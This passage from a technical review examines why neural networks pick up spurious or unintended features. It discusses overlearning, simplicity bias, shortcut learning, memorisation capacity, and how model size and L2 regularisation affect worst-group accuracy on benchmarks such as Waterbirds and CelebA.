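where φ is the function that turns an output into a probability. With λ at 0.9, the loss is lowest at a γ_s of about 2.2 if the network has not learned the core feature at all. As γ_c grows, the best γ_s falls, but only to about 1.1. With λ at 0.6, the corresponding values are 0.4 and 0.2. This fits the experiments, in which the spurious feature faded during later training when λ was around 0.6 but not when it was high.

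Copying can also occur alongside memorisation. A clone has to fit the training set, including any exceptions, which it may memorise. Casper and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Networks of standard size or larger fitted at least 99% of these labels, and the number of redundant units still more than doubled each time the width doubled.

The copying view is more convincing as an objection to the looser idea that each additional neuron brings in another unintended signal. When its two conditions hold, most neurons added beyond the critical width do seem to duplicate existing ones. Below that width, added neurons may learn either intended or spurious features. Qiu and colleagues point out that neurons that learn a spurious feature take up capacity, so a small enough network may never learn the intended one. Making that network wider could reduce its reliance on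 the spurious feature.

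## The view that the data and the course of training decide what else is learned

Copying explains how a signal comes to occupy many neurons, but not why the network learned it. Some researchers look for the reason in the training data and in the order in which gradient descent picks up signals. On this view, whether a network learns a signal depends mostly on how easy the signal is to extract from the input and how well it predicts the label, and less on network size and regularisation. The supporting evidence seems contradictory at first, because some experiments find that networks hold a lot of information their tasks don't require, while others find that networks ignore information that would have helped.

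### Overlearning

Song and Shmatikov use "overlearning" to mean that a network learns to recognise attributes that are neither part of its task nor correlated with its labels. The gender classifier that revealed race is one of their examples. They trained networks on several simple tasks, then used a second network to probe the last hidden layer for another attribute.

| Task | Attribute read from the last hidden layer | Guessing | Accuracy |
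|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Gender of a face | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Which of 365 kinds of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| Age of a tweet's author | Which of 151 authors | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| Score of a review | Which of 137 authors | 15.9% | 33.1% |
| Patient's mortality risk | Age group | 16.0% | 32.5% |

Knowing a person's gender label helps only a little in guessing who they are. The most common person makes up only 1.4% of the images, so always guessing the most common man or woman to match the label would be right at most 2.8% of the time.

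Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race and tested them on faces of four races. Race could still be read with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy, depending on the race of the training faces, which is almost the same as the 62.2% for the classifier trained on all four races.

### The conjecture about complex data

To find out where the extra information comes from, Song and Shmatikov compared networks trained to recognise gender with networks trained to recognise race or identity. The early layers of both kinds learned very similar features very early in training. Such general features would help with almost any task involving faces.

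They conjecture that complex training data produces general features. The idea comes from earlier theory that overparametrised networks find simple solutions when each class contains only a few distinct clusters of examples. To test it, they trained one gender classifier on photographs of 50 people and another on photographs of 500, with the same number of images and the same settings. Photographs of 25 women form fewer clusters than photographs of 250, so the first classifier had simpler data. Its activations stayed closer to those of the network before training.

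This comparison changes the data and keeps the network fixed, as a test of the conjecture should. But it measures how far the activations moved from their starting point, and they could move a long way while the network discards everything about race and identity. The theory behind the conjecture also assumes overparametrisation, so spare capacity may be one of the conditions for overlearning even if the conjecture is right.

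The networks for faces were small by current standards, with three convolutional layers and two further hidden layers. This design still has roughly 160,000 to 330,000 weights, depending on how it treats the edges of the image, and the race experiment had only about 18,400 training faces. With at least eight weights for every face, the network may well have been overparametrised, so spare capacity remains a possible cause. Song and Shmatikov did not vary the width, the weight decay or the dropout rate, so their results do not show how much capacity and regularisation matter compared with the data.

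Panwar, Tater and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Overlearning through Disentangled Representations by Suppressing Unknown Tasks*, attribute the same phenomenon to learning capacity. They generated pictures of simple objects in which shape, size, colour, location and background varied independently, and trained an Inception network to recognise shape. From the Inception network's last layer, a second network could read the object's location with 99.98% accuracy, its size with 97.3% and the type of background with 92.1%. Colour was harder to read, with 51.3% accuracy compared with 14.3% for guessing.

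They scored five architectures on how well each kept to its assigned task, but did not test their explanation by varying one network's capacity. Inception did worst, although the two VGG networks tested have many times more parameters in their standard forms. The five architectures differ in design as well as size, so this is only weak evidence that capacity is not the main factor.

### What an untrained network already reveals

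These accuracies are compared with guessing, but the probing studies described earlier showed that even an untrained network can reveal a good deal about its input.

Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, used a linear probe on the activations of three networks with the same architecture to identify which of six research sites had produced a brain scan. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.948 for a network trained on about 41,000 brain scans, 0.926 for one trained on CT scans and 0.956 for one with random weights. Applied directly to the raw scans, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points, it scored 0.95. Differences between scanners are easy to detect in the images themselves, and the networks preserve them.

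*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports a similar result for molecules. A probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on a trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy.

If a gender classifier reveals race equally well whichever faces it was trained on, training may have had little to do with the result of the single-race experiment. Skin tone affects large areas of a photograph, so a random transformation could easily preserve it.

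Training can still make a signal easier to read. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested five models not trained to recognise sex. A classifier predicted sex from their outputs with 68% to 95% accuracy, averaged over the two sexes. Rahbar's shrunken raw scans gave about 67% on the same measure. The comparison is loose because the people and the image processing differed, but the best of the five models probably made sex easier to read than a coarse scan does.

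For faces, the best evidence that training contributes comes from another of Song and Shmatikov's experiments. They took the convolutional layers of a trained gender classifier, added new layers on top and trained the network further on a small set of labelled images to recognise identity. It was 7 to 15 percentage points more accurate than a network trained from random weights on the same images. The advantage was smaller for race, between 0.3 and 4.7 points, and there was no consistent advantage for the age of patients. Learning gender evidently produced features that help to identify people, though general features such as edges and outlines might be enough to explain the gain.

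Attempts to strip such attributes out of a network have generally either made it worse at its own task or left the attribute partly readable. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) proves that when the input leaves some uncertainty about the label, any representation useful for the task must leak information about some other attribute, whatever technique produced it. For such tasks, neither a smaller network nor a different penalty could remove every extra signal.

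### Which irrelevant signals survive training

Hermann and Lampinen did include the untrained baseline. Besides the pictures of letters, they generated images that each showed a shape with a texture and a colour, and trained networks to recognise one of the three. Before training, colour was the easiest to read from the upper layers, followed by shape and then texture. As with the letters, training on one property made that property easier to read and the others harder.

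In another version, two properties each predicted the label perfectly, so a network could have used either or both. After training, one was always much easier to read from the network than the other. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier than texture, the same order as before training. The less readable property sometimes became harder to read than in an untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

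They also made one property a perfect predictor and varied how often a second one matched it. Training suppressed the second property by about the same amount at most levels of correlation, and slightly strengthened it only when it matched the first about 90% of the time. A spurious feature may therefore need to be a very good predictor before training makes it easier to read. The background in Waterbirds matches the bird 95% of the time, which is in that range.

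Networks sometimes relied on an easy feature even when a harder one predicted the label better. Hermann and Lampinen built inputs from 32 binary numbers, half carrying an easy feature and half a hard one. A weighted sum was enough to extract the easy feature, while the hard one required combining numbers nonlinearly. The network still relied mainly on the easy feature when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard one matched it 90% of the time.

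A probe could also recover the easy feature when it had no relation to the label, but could reliably recover the hard feature only when the network was using it. If this holds more widely, most of the extra signals a network carries should take little computation to extract.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions first, or exclusively. Some researchers had credited it with making networks work well on new data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how extreme this bias can be. They defined a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes using that feature alone. A "linear" feature needs one piece, while a "5-slab" feature, in which the classes alternate across five bands, needs four.

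One dataset had a single linear feature and many 5-slab features, and each feature alone predicted the label perfectly. After training, the team shuffled features between examples to see which ones the network used. Shuffling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the others had almost no effect, even when there were 249 of them and the network had 2,000 hidden units. When the team removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy. So the networks had the capacity to use the complex features but did not use them when a simpler one was available.

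The same happened with images that joined a handwritten zero or one to a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. In further tests on these datasets, neither an L2 penalty nor dropout changed the outcome.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer and inputs of *d* numbers, where one number is a linear feature, one is a 3-slab feature and the rest are noise. After training, each hidden unit's weight on the linear feature is roughly √*d* times its weight on the slab. The theorem covers networks with up to about *d*²/log *d* hidden units, including heavily overparametrised ones.

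Capacity played a larger role in another of their experiments. They weakened the linear feature so that it could classify only 95% of examples correctly, while every 7-slab feature could still classify all of them. Networks with 100 to 300 units per layer still used only the linear feature, and got 94% to 95% of new examples right. Yet they fitted between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples, more than the linear feature alone allows. They must have memorised most of the training examples that the linear feature misclassified instead of learning the slabs, as the capacity claim predicts. Width made little difference within this range, but even the smallest of these networks had enough capacity to memorise these examples.

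It is uncertain how general the bias is. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations relied on partly synthetic data because features had no general definition. *Position* (2026), which reviews work on how networks learn over time, raises the possibility that networks favour frequent patterns, and that these just happen to be simple in natural data.

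The optimiser matters too. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes results for two-layer linear networks in which ordinary gradient descent learns the components of the solution one by one, starting with the strongest. A variant called spectral gradient descent learns them all at the same speed and so loses this form of simplicity bias.

### Why gradient descent finds the shortcut first

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (June 2026), LaBonte and Muthukumar give a step-by-step proof of how this process unfolds in a small nonlinear network. Each input consists of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The core feature is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two numbers, so the label is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. The third number is the spurious feature, or shortcut, and equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers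 are noise.

The network has one hidden layer, and gradient descent trains all its weights without a weight penalty. Each step uses new examples, so there is no fixed set of exceptions for the network to memorise. If it still follows the shortcut, the causes proposed in earlier sections cannot fully explain why.

At the start, the network's outputs are close to zero, and the update to a weight depends mainly on how well its input agrees with the label. For the third number, the average of input times label is 1 − 2λ, or 0.9 when 5% of examples are exceptions. For each of the first two it is zero, because neither number alone determines whether the two differ. To use them, a hidden unit has to respond to both together, and with its random starting weights it does so only weakly.

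Both features then grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a head start of about √*d*. Once the shortcut makes the network confident on the ordinary examples, the XOR feature almost stops growing, much as in gradient starvation.

According to the theorem, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions as *d* increases. This takes about as many training examples as the network would need to learn XOR with no shortcut present. The result holds across a very wide range of network sizes, from a little more than (log *d*)⁵ hidden units up to a fixed power of *d*. However, λ must be much smaller than 1/log *d*, so the exceptions become ever rarer as the inputs get longer.

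The evidence for constant λ comes from simulations with 100 inputs and as few as ten hidden units. If exceptions were common enough, the shortcut's weights stopped growing and then shrank, and several units began to learn XOR at around step 500. The network eventually classified both kinds of example correctly. Some units held XOR and others held the shortcut, which the network never entirely forgot. Qiu and colleagues had seen the same division in their experiments.

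LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a simplified version with a single hidden unit. There, the XOR weight grows at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ).

The table shows what their formulas give if the XOR weight starts at 0.001. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Share of exceptions | Growth rate of the XOR weight | Time until it overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 18 |
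| 5% | 0.28 | 27 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 571 |

Cutting the exceptions from 5% to 0.1% makes the core feature take about 21 times as long to catch up. In practice, training might end before then, or the network might memorise the few exceptions first.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reaches a compatible result for a linearised network, which changes only slightly during training. The network at first learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature if the spurious feature's strength multiplied by (2α − 1) exceeds the core feature's strength, where α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label.

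### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. To transmit the labels of *N* examples, one could send a model and then correct its mistakes. The cost in bits, leaving out a part that is the same for every model, is

bits to describe the model + *N* × extra bits per example.

They propose that networks behave as if they were minimising this total. In an invented example, a background rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and needs 0.3 extra bits per example, while a bird rule takes 5,000 bits and needs 0.1. The background rule has the smaller total up to 20,000 examples, and after that the bird rule does.

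More data can also lead a network to learn extra signals. Suppose a third rule adds subtle clues about where each photograph was taken, and takes 25,000 bits with no extra bits per example. Beyond 200,000 examples, this rule needs the fewest bits in total, but it may fail on photographs from new places. The bird rule therefore needs the fewest bits only between 20,000 and 200,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits that carried a simple spurious colour and a complicated watermark. As the training set grew, networks switched from one feature to another in the order the theory predicts. The theory applies to learners that could represent any of the candidate rules. A network too small to store the watermarks could never make the last switch, so capacity still limits what a network can learn.

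### Where in the network shortcuts form

Training order also affects particular layers. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) divided four kinds of image network into six blocks each, from the first layer to the final linear one. They trained some blocks on skewed data, in which a spurious feature nearly always matched the label, and the others on clean data, in which the feature did not help predict the label. They measured the error of each combination on clean test images.

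On Waterbirds, a ResNet-18 trained entirely on clean data had an error rate of 2.1%, and one trained entirely on skewed data had an error rate of 18.2%. Training only the final layer on clean data would have removed 67% of the difference. Across three datasets and four architectures, this share ranged from 67% to 88% when the spurious feature was at its most common.

Tsoy and Konstantinov describe this as the last layer "forgetting" the core feature. But, as with last-layer retraining, such a large gain from changing only the final layer suggests that the activations still contained the core feature. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helped preserve it. On Waterbirds, most of the remaining loss arose in the block just before the last.

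Earlier blocks did more to encode the spurious feature, but which blocks contributed most depended on the feature. The second and third blocks of one network accounted for 80% of the encoding when the feature was a small digit in the corner of each image. When the feature was gender in CelebA, the fifth block accounted for about 60% in all four architectures.

The dataset explained 45.7% of the variation in where networks encoded the spurious feature, and the architecture explained 26.3%. The choice of optimiser explained the most variation in where they lost the core feature (33.5%), followed by how often the spurious feature matched the label (21.0%). These figures fit the view that data and training matter most, but they measure where the problem occurs rather than how large it is, and the study did not vary network width.

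### Too few signals and too many

Simplicity bias predicts that a network will learn too few signals, while overlearning means that it learns too many. Part of this conflict arises because the experiments measured different things. Shah and colleagues shuffled features and watched the output to test which features the network used, while Song and Shmatikov trained a second network, or probe, on the activations to test what they encoded. A gender classifier could encode race but give it no weight in the final layer. A probe would then find race, but shuffling race would not change the output.

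The two kinds of signal also differ in their relation to the label. The slab features competed with the linear feature to predict the same label, and once the linear feature had reduced the loss, little was left to drive learning of the slab features. Race does not compete with the features that reveal gender. Neither strengthening nor removing the network's representation of race would do much to reduce the loss.

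A complex feature can disappear from a network's activations as well as from its output, so the distinction between encoding and use does not explain everything. Hermann and Lampinen could read their hard feature from the activations only when the network used it. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise had trouble reading the car or truck from networks that could rely on a digit. Ease of extraction may explain these cases. A signal that is plain in the input can pass through a network that does not use it, whereas one that takes several steps to compute will be missing unless training rewards those steps.

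Identity is the hardest case for this explanation. A third of the time, a classifier trained only on gender revealed which of 500 people was in a picture of 50 by 50 pixels, though telling so many people apart at that resolution does not look easy. The task may be easier than it looks, because photographs of the same celebrity often share a hairstyle or lighting. Or, as Song and Shmatikov suppose, learning gender from so many different people may create features that separate them. Probing an untrained copy of the network would help to decide between these two possibilities, and repeating the experiment at several widths and strengths of weight decay would show whether width or weight decay matters.

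## Do larger models rely more on unintended features?

If the data mostly determine what a network learns, making the network larger should change little. Sagawa and colleagues found that a larger network could do serious harm, but only under reweighted training, which needs a group label for every training example. Such labels are often unavailable. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied standard training, which doesn't need them, and found that making a network larger either helped the worst group or made no clear difference.

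### Larger networks under standard training

The experiments used ResNet, VGG and MobileNet image networks and BERT, an early language model. The networks varied in width and depth, and some started from pretrained weights and others from random ones. The tasks were Waterbirds, two from CelebA, and MultiNLI, in which a network judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature in MultiNLI is negation, because words such as "never" are far more common in contradictions.

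Larger pretrained networks did steadily better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% lower worst-group error than a ResNet-18, which has roughly a fifth as many parameters. Size made almost no difference for pretrained networks on CelebA, or for networks trained from scratch on any task.

Pham and colleagues also repeated Sagawa and colleagues' two designs with standard instead of reweighted training, and widening the networks no longer increased worst-group error. On Waterbirds, this error fell at first and then stayed around 50% beyond 1,000 random features. The training objective therefore explains most of the disagreement, because under standard training even small networks do poorly on the worst group, so larger ones do not look worse by comparison.

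Pretraining explains some of the rest. A larger pretrained ResNet also learns better features from ImageNet, whose thousand classes include dozens of bird species. The gain on Waterbirds may come from those features rather than from size itself, which would explain why networks trained from scratch did not improve.

Worst-group error is also only an indirect measure of reliance, and Pham and colleagues did not swap backgrounds to test whether larger networks relied on them less. Increasing model size also helped much less than using group labels. In their comparison, standard training reached 39.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, against 84.6% for a method that minimises the worst group's loss.

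*The Group Robustness is in the Details* covers pretrained image networks and BERT models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. When training balanced the classes with a method that suited the dataset, larger models raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points if they fitted every training example, and by up to 40 points if they did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, increasing model size either made no difference to worst-group accuracy or lowered it.

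The worst cases were on CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are a spurious feature for predicting toxicity. Even with suitable balancing, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell slightly once models could fit every training example, which is consistent with the capacity claim. On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy kept rising past that point.

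*How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) is a mathematical study of standard training. In its model, inputs *x* have the same distribution in the majority and minority groups, but the label is β₁·*x* plus noise in the majority and β₀·*x* plus noise in the minority. The paper shows that overparametrisation always improves minority performance in random-features regression, but can worsen it in plain linear regression when the labels contain little noise.

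The improvement is limited because, with plentiful data, a single model learns roughly the average of β₁ and β₀, weighted by group size. If the majority makes up 80% of the data, the minority's squared error approaches 0.8² = 0.64 times the squared distance between β₁ and β₀, even in a very large model. The setup also has no spurious feature, since the inputs don't indicate group membership. The result is therefore compatible with the proof by Sagawa and colleagues that large models can do worse.

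### Faults in the final layer

A large network can perform poorly on a small group of examples even though its activations contain the information needed to classify them correctly. In *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) show that in certain settings only the final layer is at fault, and describe two corrections that can be applied after standard training. The first retrains the final layer. The second keeps all weights fixed and shifts the decision threshold, the score above which the network chooses a class, by a different amount for each value of the spurious attribute.

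To see how the threshold can help, suppose a network's score for "waterbird" is

0.5 × bird + 1 × background,

where each term is +1 for water and −1 for land. With a threshold of 0, a landbird on water scores +0.5 and the network calls it a waterbird. A threshold of +1 on water and −1 on land cancels the background's contribution, and the network gets all four groups right. This works because the background shifts the score by the same amount for every bird. Menon and colleagues found such consistent shifts in the scores of trained networks.

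*Re-Evaluating Group Robustness* (2025) applies a similar correction to networks after standard training on CelebA. It reports that rescaling the outputs raised worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 88.5% when the scaling was tuned for that measure. Kirichenko and colleagues reached almost the same level by retraining the last layer.

Menon and colleagues found that, with such a correction, larger models can have lower worst-group error than smaller ones. But the uncorrected network relies on the background, and the new thresholds only offset that reliance. Applying them also requires knowing the background of every new image.

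Memorisation can explain why the final layer still gives the bird too little weight. Once a network has memorised the exceptions in its training data, they produce almost no training error, so further training does little to increase that weight. It also matters which part of the model was widened, because the Waterbirds models of Sagawa and colleagues all used the same fixed image features.

### Do language models have capacity to spare?

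Most of the image networks could fit their training data exactly, but today's language models may have far more data than they can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured storage in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small models on random sequences, which contain no general pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. Each token was drawn from 2,048 possibilities and takes 11 bits to record, so a sequence takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The better a trained model predicts a sequence, the fewer bits someone with access to the model needs to record it. The total number of bits saved across all sequences is the amount the model has memorised.

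As the training set grew, this total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Raising the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits increased the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites published estimates ranging from 2 to 4 bits.

Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token. Such a model is not overparametrised for its pretraining data, because it cannot come close to fitting every example exactly.

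In their experiments on real text, models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity. When the training data exceeded that capacity, memorisation fell and predictions on new text improved. One explanation they offer is that a model with no room to store passages separately has to share information between them. But the link between water and waterbirds is also a general pattern, so running out of capacity could as easily increase a model's reliance on a shortcut as reduce it.

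A network with enough capacity to memorise its training examples can learn the general rule without memorising them first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small language-model architectures on division modulo a prime number, using half of all possible problems. Some small networks learned the rule this way, while larger ones memorised the examples first and learned the rule later, a delay known as grokking.

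Song and Ye explain this as a race. They found that the number of passes through the data needed to memorise random labels was about

12.1 × *e*^(11.1*f*),

where *f* is the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. Data filling half the capacity take about 3,100 passes, while data filling a tenth take about 37. Growth in size sped up memorising more than it sped up learning the rule. If memorising exceptions competes with learning a core feature in the same way, size would favour memorising, as the capacity claim predicts. Their data contained no spurious feature, however, so they did not test this.

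Exceptions also take much less capacity to memorise than a whole dataset. Recording which 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images are exceptions takes about 1,370 bits. Even at 0.785 bits per parameter, the capacity Song and Ye measured for labels, this would take fewer than 2,000 parameters. A language model that cannot memorise its corpus might still memorise the exceptions to many correlations, if they appeared often enough in training. Comparing a model's total capacity with the size of its training data therefore doesn't settle whether it has enough capacity to memorise exceptions.

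Models are more likely to have spare capacity in fine-tuning, which uses much less data than pretraining. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures the capacity of adapters, small sets of extra weights that engineers train while leaving the original model unchanged. On one model with 1.5 billion parameters, an adapter stored at least 2 bits per adapter parameter. At that rate, a billion trainable parameters could store 100,000 bits for each of 20,000 examples. Even if pretraining left only a hundredth of this capacity free, that would be enough to memorise a short answer to each example. A model that is far from overparametrised in pretraining can therefore be heavily overparametrised in fine-tuning.

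### Shortcuts in fine-tuning data

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned three sizes of the language model OLMo 2 on 21,606 examples that linked pairs of names, such as a place and its country. They deliberately gave each subject area its own sentence structure, so a model could use the grammar to guess what kind of answer to give. They then tested the models on pairs from one subject area put into the sentence structure of another.

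| Model size | Usual sentence structure | Structure from another area | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 42% | 51 points |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 41 points |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 54 points |

The drop shows no steady trend with model size. All three models also gave the expected answer at least 90% of the time when antonyms replaced key words in the usual sentence and reversed its meaning. But when Shaib and colleagues reworded the sentences, the drop grew with size, from 9 to 12 to 34 points, partly because the larger models handled rewording better within the usual subject area and so had more accuracy to lose.

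Accidental correlations in the training data gave a similar result. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared versions of the Tülu 3 model with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. For example, the answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian happened to be short in those data, and the models learned to answer briefly in these languages. Models of every size picked up the tested correlations. The smallest model did so most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

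*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) gives accuracies for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on an instruction-following task. Under one training method, raising the share of spurious examples from 10% to 90% lowered accuracy by 1.6, 3.2 and 4.2 points respectively. The larger models lost slightly more but were still more accurate at both levels. Under another method, the smallest model was the most accurate when 90% of examples were spurious.

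These comparisons cover size differences of up to fiftyfold, but even the smallest models were probably big enough to memorise the exceptions in their fine-tuning data. If so, the lack of a trend across these models does not show what happens when a model first becomes big enough to memorise them, which is the change that matters most to the capacity claim.

### Shortcuts in the prompt

A language model can also follow a misleading cue in its prompt without any training on that cue. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how much a wrong answer's score (the number the model converts into a probability) rose when that answer appeared in the text before a question. They tested Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters.

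Larger models were less affected by false statements but more prone to copying irrelevant words. After a false statement, such as one naming Munich as Germany's capital, the wrong answer's score rose on average by 9.69 in the smallest model and by 2.30 in the largest. After an unrelated word, such as "calculator", that word's score rose by 0.82 in the smallest model and by 1.97 in the largest. The Pythia models showed the same pattern even though they all trained on the same text, so it cannot be due only to larger models having seen more data.

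A false rule with several worked examples is harder for models to resist than a single false statement. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models examples that consistently followed a pseudoscientific rule, then asked a question whose correct answer differed from the rule's. Among responses that matched either the correct answer or the false rule, the share that were correct fell from 27.6% for the smallest Qwen3 base model (0.6 billion parameters) to 24.1% for the largest they tested (14 billion). Over the same range, accuracy on an ordinary test of learning from examples rose from 44.9% to 72.3%.

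Removing the examples raised the share of correct answers by about 30 points on average, compared with 7.5 points for removing the statement of the rule. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from examples, which probably offsets their better resistance to falsehoods. Newer models varied widely, from 13.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 55.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. How far this counts as a failure is debatable, since people usually give a model examples for it to follow. The prompts only hint that the rule does not apply, for instance by presenting it as someone's personal theory.

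Older studies reported a more uniform trend. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) concludes that larger models exploit shortcuts in prompts more. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) reports the same for LLaMA2-Chat when it answered directly, but the largest version did best on most datasets when prompted to reason step by step. The older trend may therefore be weak evidence about current models that reason before they answer.

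Model size is an especially poor predictor of reliance on unintended features across model families. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), changing the form of the prompt moved accuracy on a sentiment task by 20 points for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 3 points for a Qwen model with 3 billion and 92 points for a reasoning model with 7 billion.

### When size hurts, helps or makes no difference

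The table covers worst-group accuracy for the classifiers and resistance to the misleading cue for the language models.

| Setting | Effect of greater size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted training, Waterbirds and CelebA | Hurt | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Training on groups cut to equal size | Helped | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Standard training from scratch | No clear difference | Pham and colleagues |
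| Standard training, pretrained networks | Helped on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, no difference on CelebA | Pham and colleagues |
| Pretrained networks, suitable class balancing | Mostly helped | *The Group Robustness is in the Details* |
| Pretrained networks, no balancing or an unsuitable method | No difference or hurt | *The Group Robustness is in the Details* |
| Language models fine-tuned on skewed data | No steady trend | Shaib and colleagues; Murray and colleagues |
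| False statement in the prompt | Helped | Kukreja and colleagues |
| Irrelevant word in the prompt | Hurt | Kukreja and colleagues |
| False rule with worked examples in the prompt | Hurt slightly | Li and colleagues |

For image networks, the most useful experiment would train one architecture from random weights at many widths, from too narrow to memorise the exceptions to far wider than necessary. It would train networks of each width on the same images, with and without reweighting. Swapping the backgrounds would test how much each network uses them, and a probe compared with an untrained network of the same width would test how much it has learned to encode them. If the capacity claim is right, the reweighted networks should start to rely on the background at about the width where they begin to memorise the exceptions. If reliance rose with width under standard training but the networks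 memorised no more exceptions, that would instead suggest something like the hidden penalty of very wide models.

For language models, researchers could pretrain several sizes on the same text with a known correlation added. In some runs, the same exceptions to the correlation would recur often enough to memorise, while in others every exception would be new. If larger models relied more on the correlation only when the exceptions recurred, memorisation would be the likely cause. If size had the same effect either way, something else would have to explain it, perhaps how quickly models of different sizes learn the shortcut and the intended feature.

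## Does stronger regularisation raise or lower reliance on unintended features?

Making a network larger has no consistent effect on its reliance on unintended features. Stronger regularisation often has a large effect, but it can raise or lower that reliance. In the ridge theory described earlier, an L2 penalty makes a linear model rely on a spurious feature that it would otherwise ignore. In many experiments with deep networks, a penalty seems to reduce that reliance. Much of the conflict arises because studies differ in the training objective, the features involved and what researchers measured.

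### One penalty, opposite effects

The clearest example comes from the 2019 study in which Sagawa and colleagues introduced Waterbirds. They compared standard training with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Like reweighted training, group DRO requires a group label for every training example. They raised the strength λ of the L2 penalty on their network, a ResNet-50, from the usual 0.0001 to 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. In a separate test, they kept the usual penalty but stopped training after a few passes through the data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

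| Regularisation | Waterbirds, standard training | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, standard training | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With the usual penalty, both methods fitted nearly every training image, so every group's loss was close to zero and group DRO had little to correct. The strong penalty made a perfect fit impossible, and standard training's errors then fell mainly on the exceptions. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst training group was only 35.7% with standard training, compared with 97.5% with group DRO. Average test accuracy was similar, at 95.7% for standard training and 96.6% for group DRO.

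A strongly penalised large network therefore behaves much like the small models in the 2020 paper on model size, which did well on the worst group with reweighting and badly without it. When Sagawa and colleagues reweighted the large network's training data by sampling all groups equally often, and tuned the penalty and stopping time, worst-group accuracy reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA.

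The strong penalty did not prevent all memorisation. In the smallest Waterbirds group, the group DRO network was 15.4 points less accurate on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. To compensate, the team added *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size. With *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the smaller group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

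For BERT on MultiNLI, a stronger L2 penalty gave similar or worse results, but early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

Ridge theory also implies that the effect of an L2 penalty depends on the training objective. In the two-input example, counting every group equally removes the correlation between bird and background, so the penalty no longer shifts weight to the background. Under standard training the penalty still shifts weight there, which agrees with the harm in the standard-training columns. The example doesn't explain why group DRO needed a penalty, because the reweighted model puts no weight on the background even without one.

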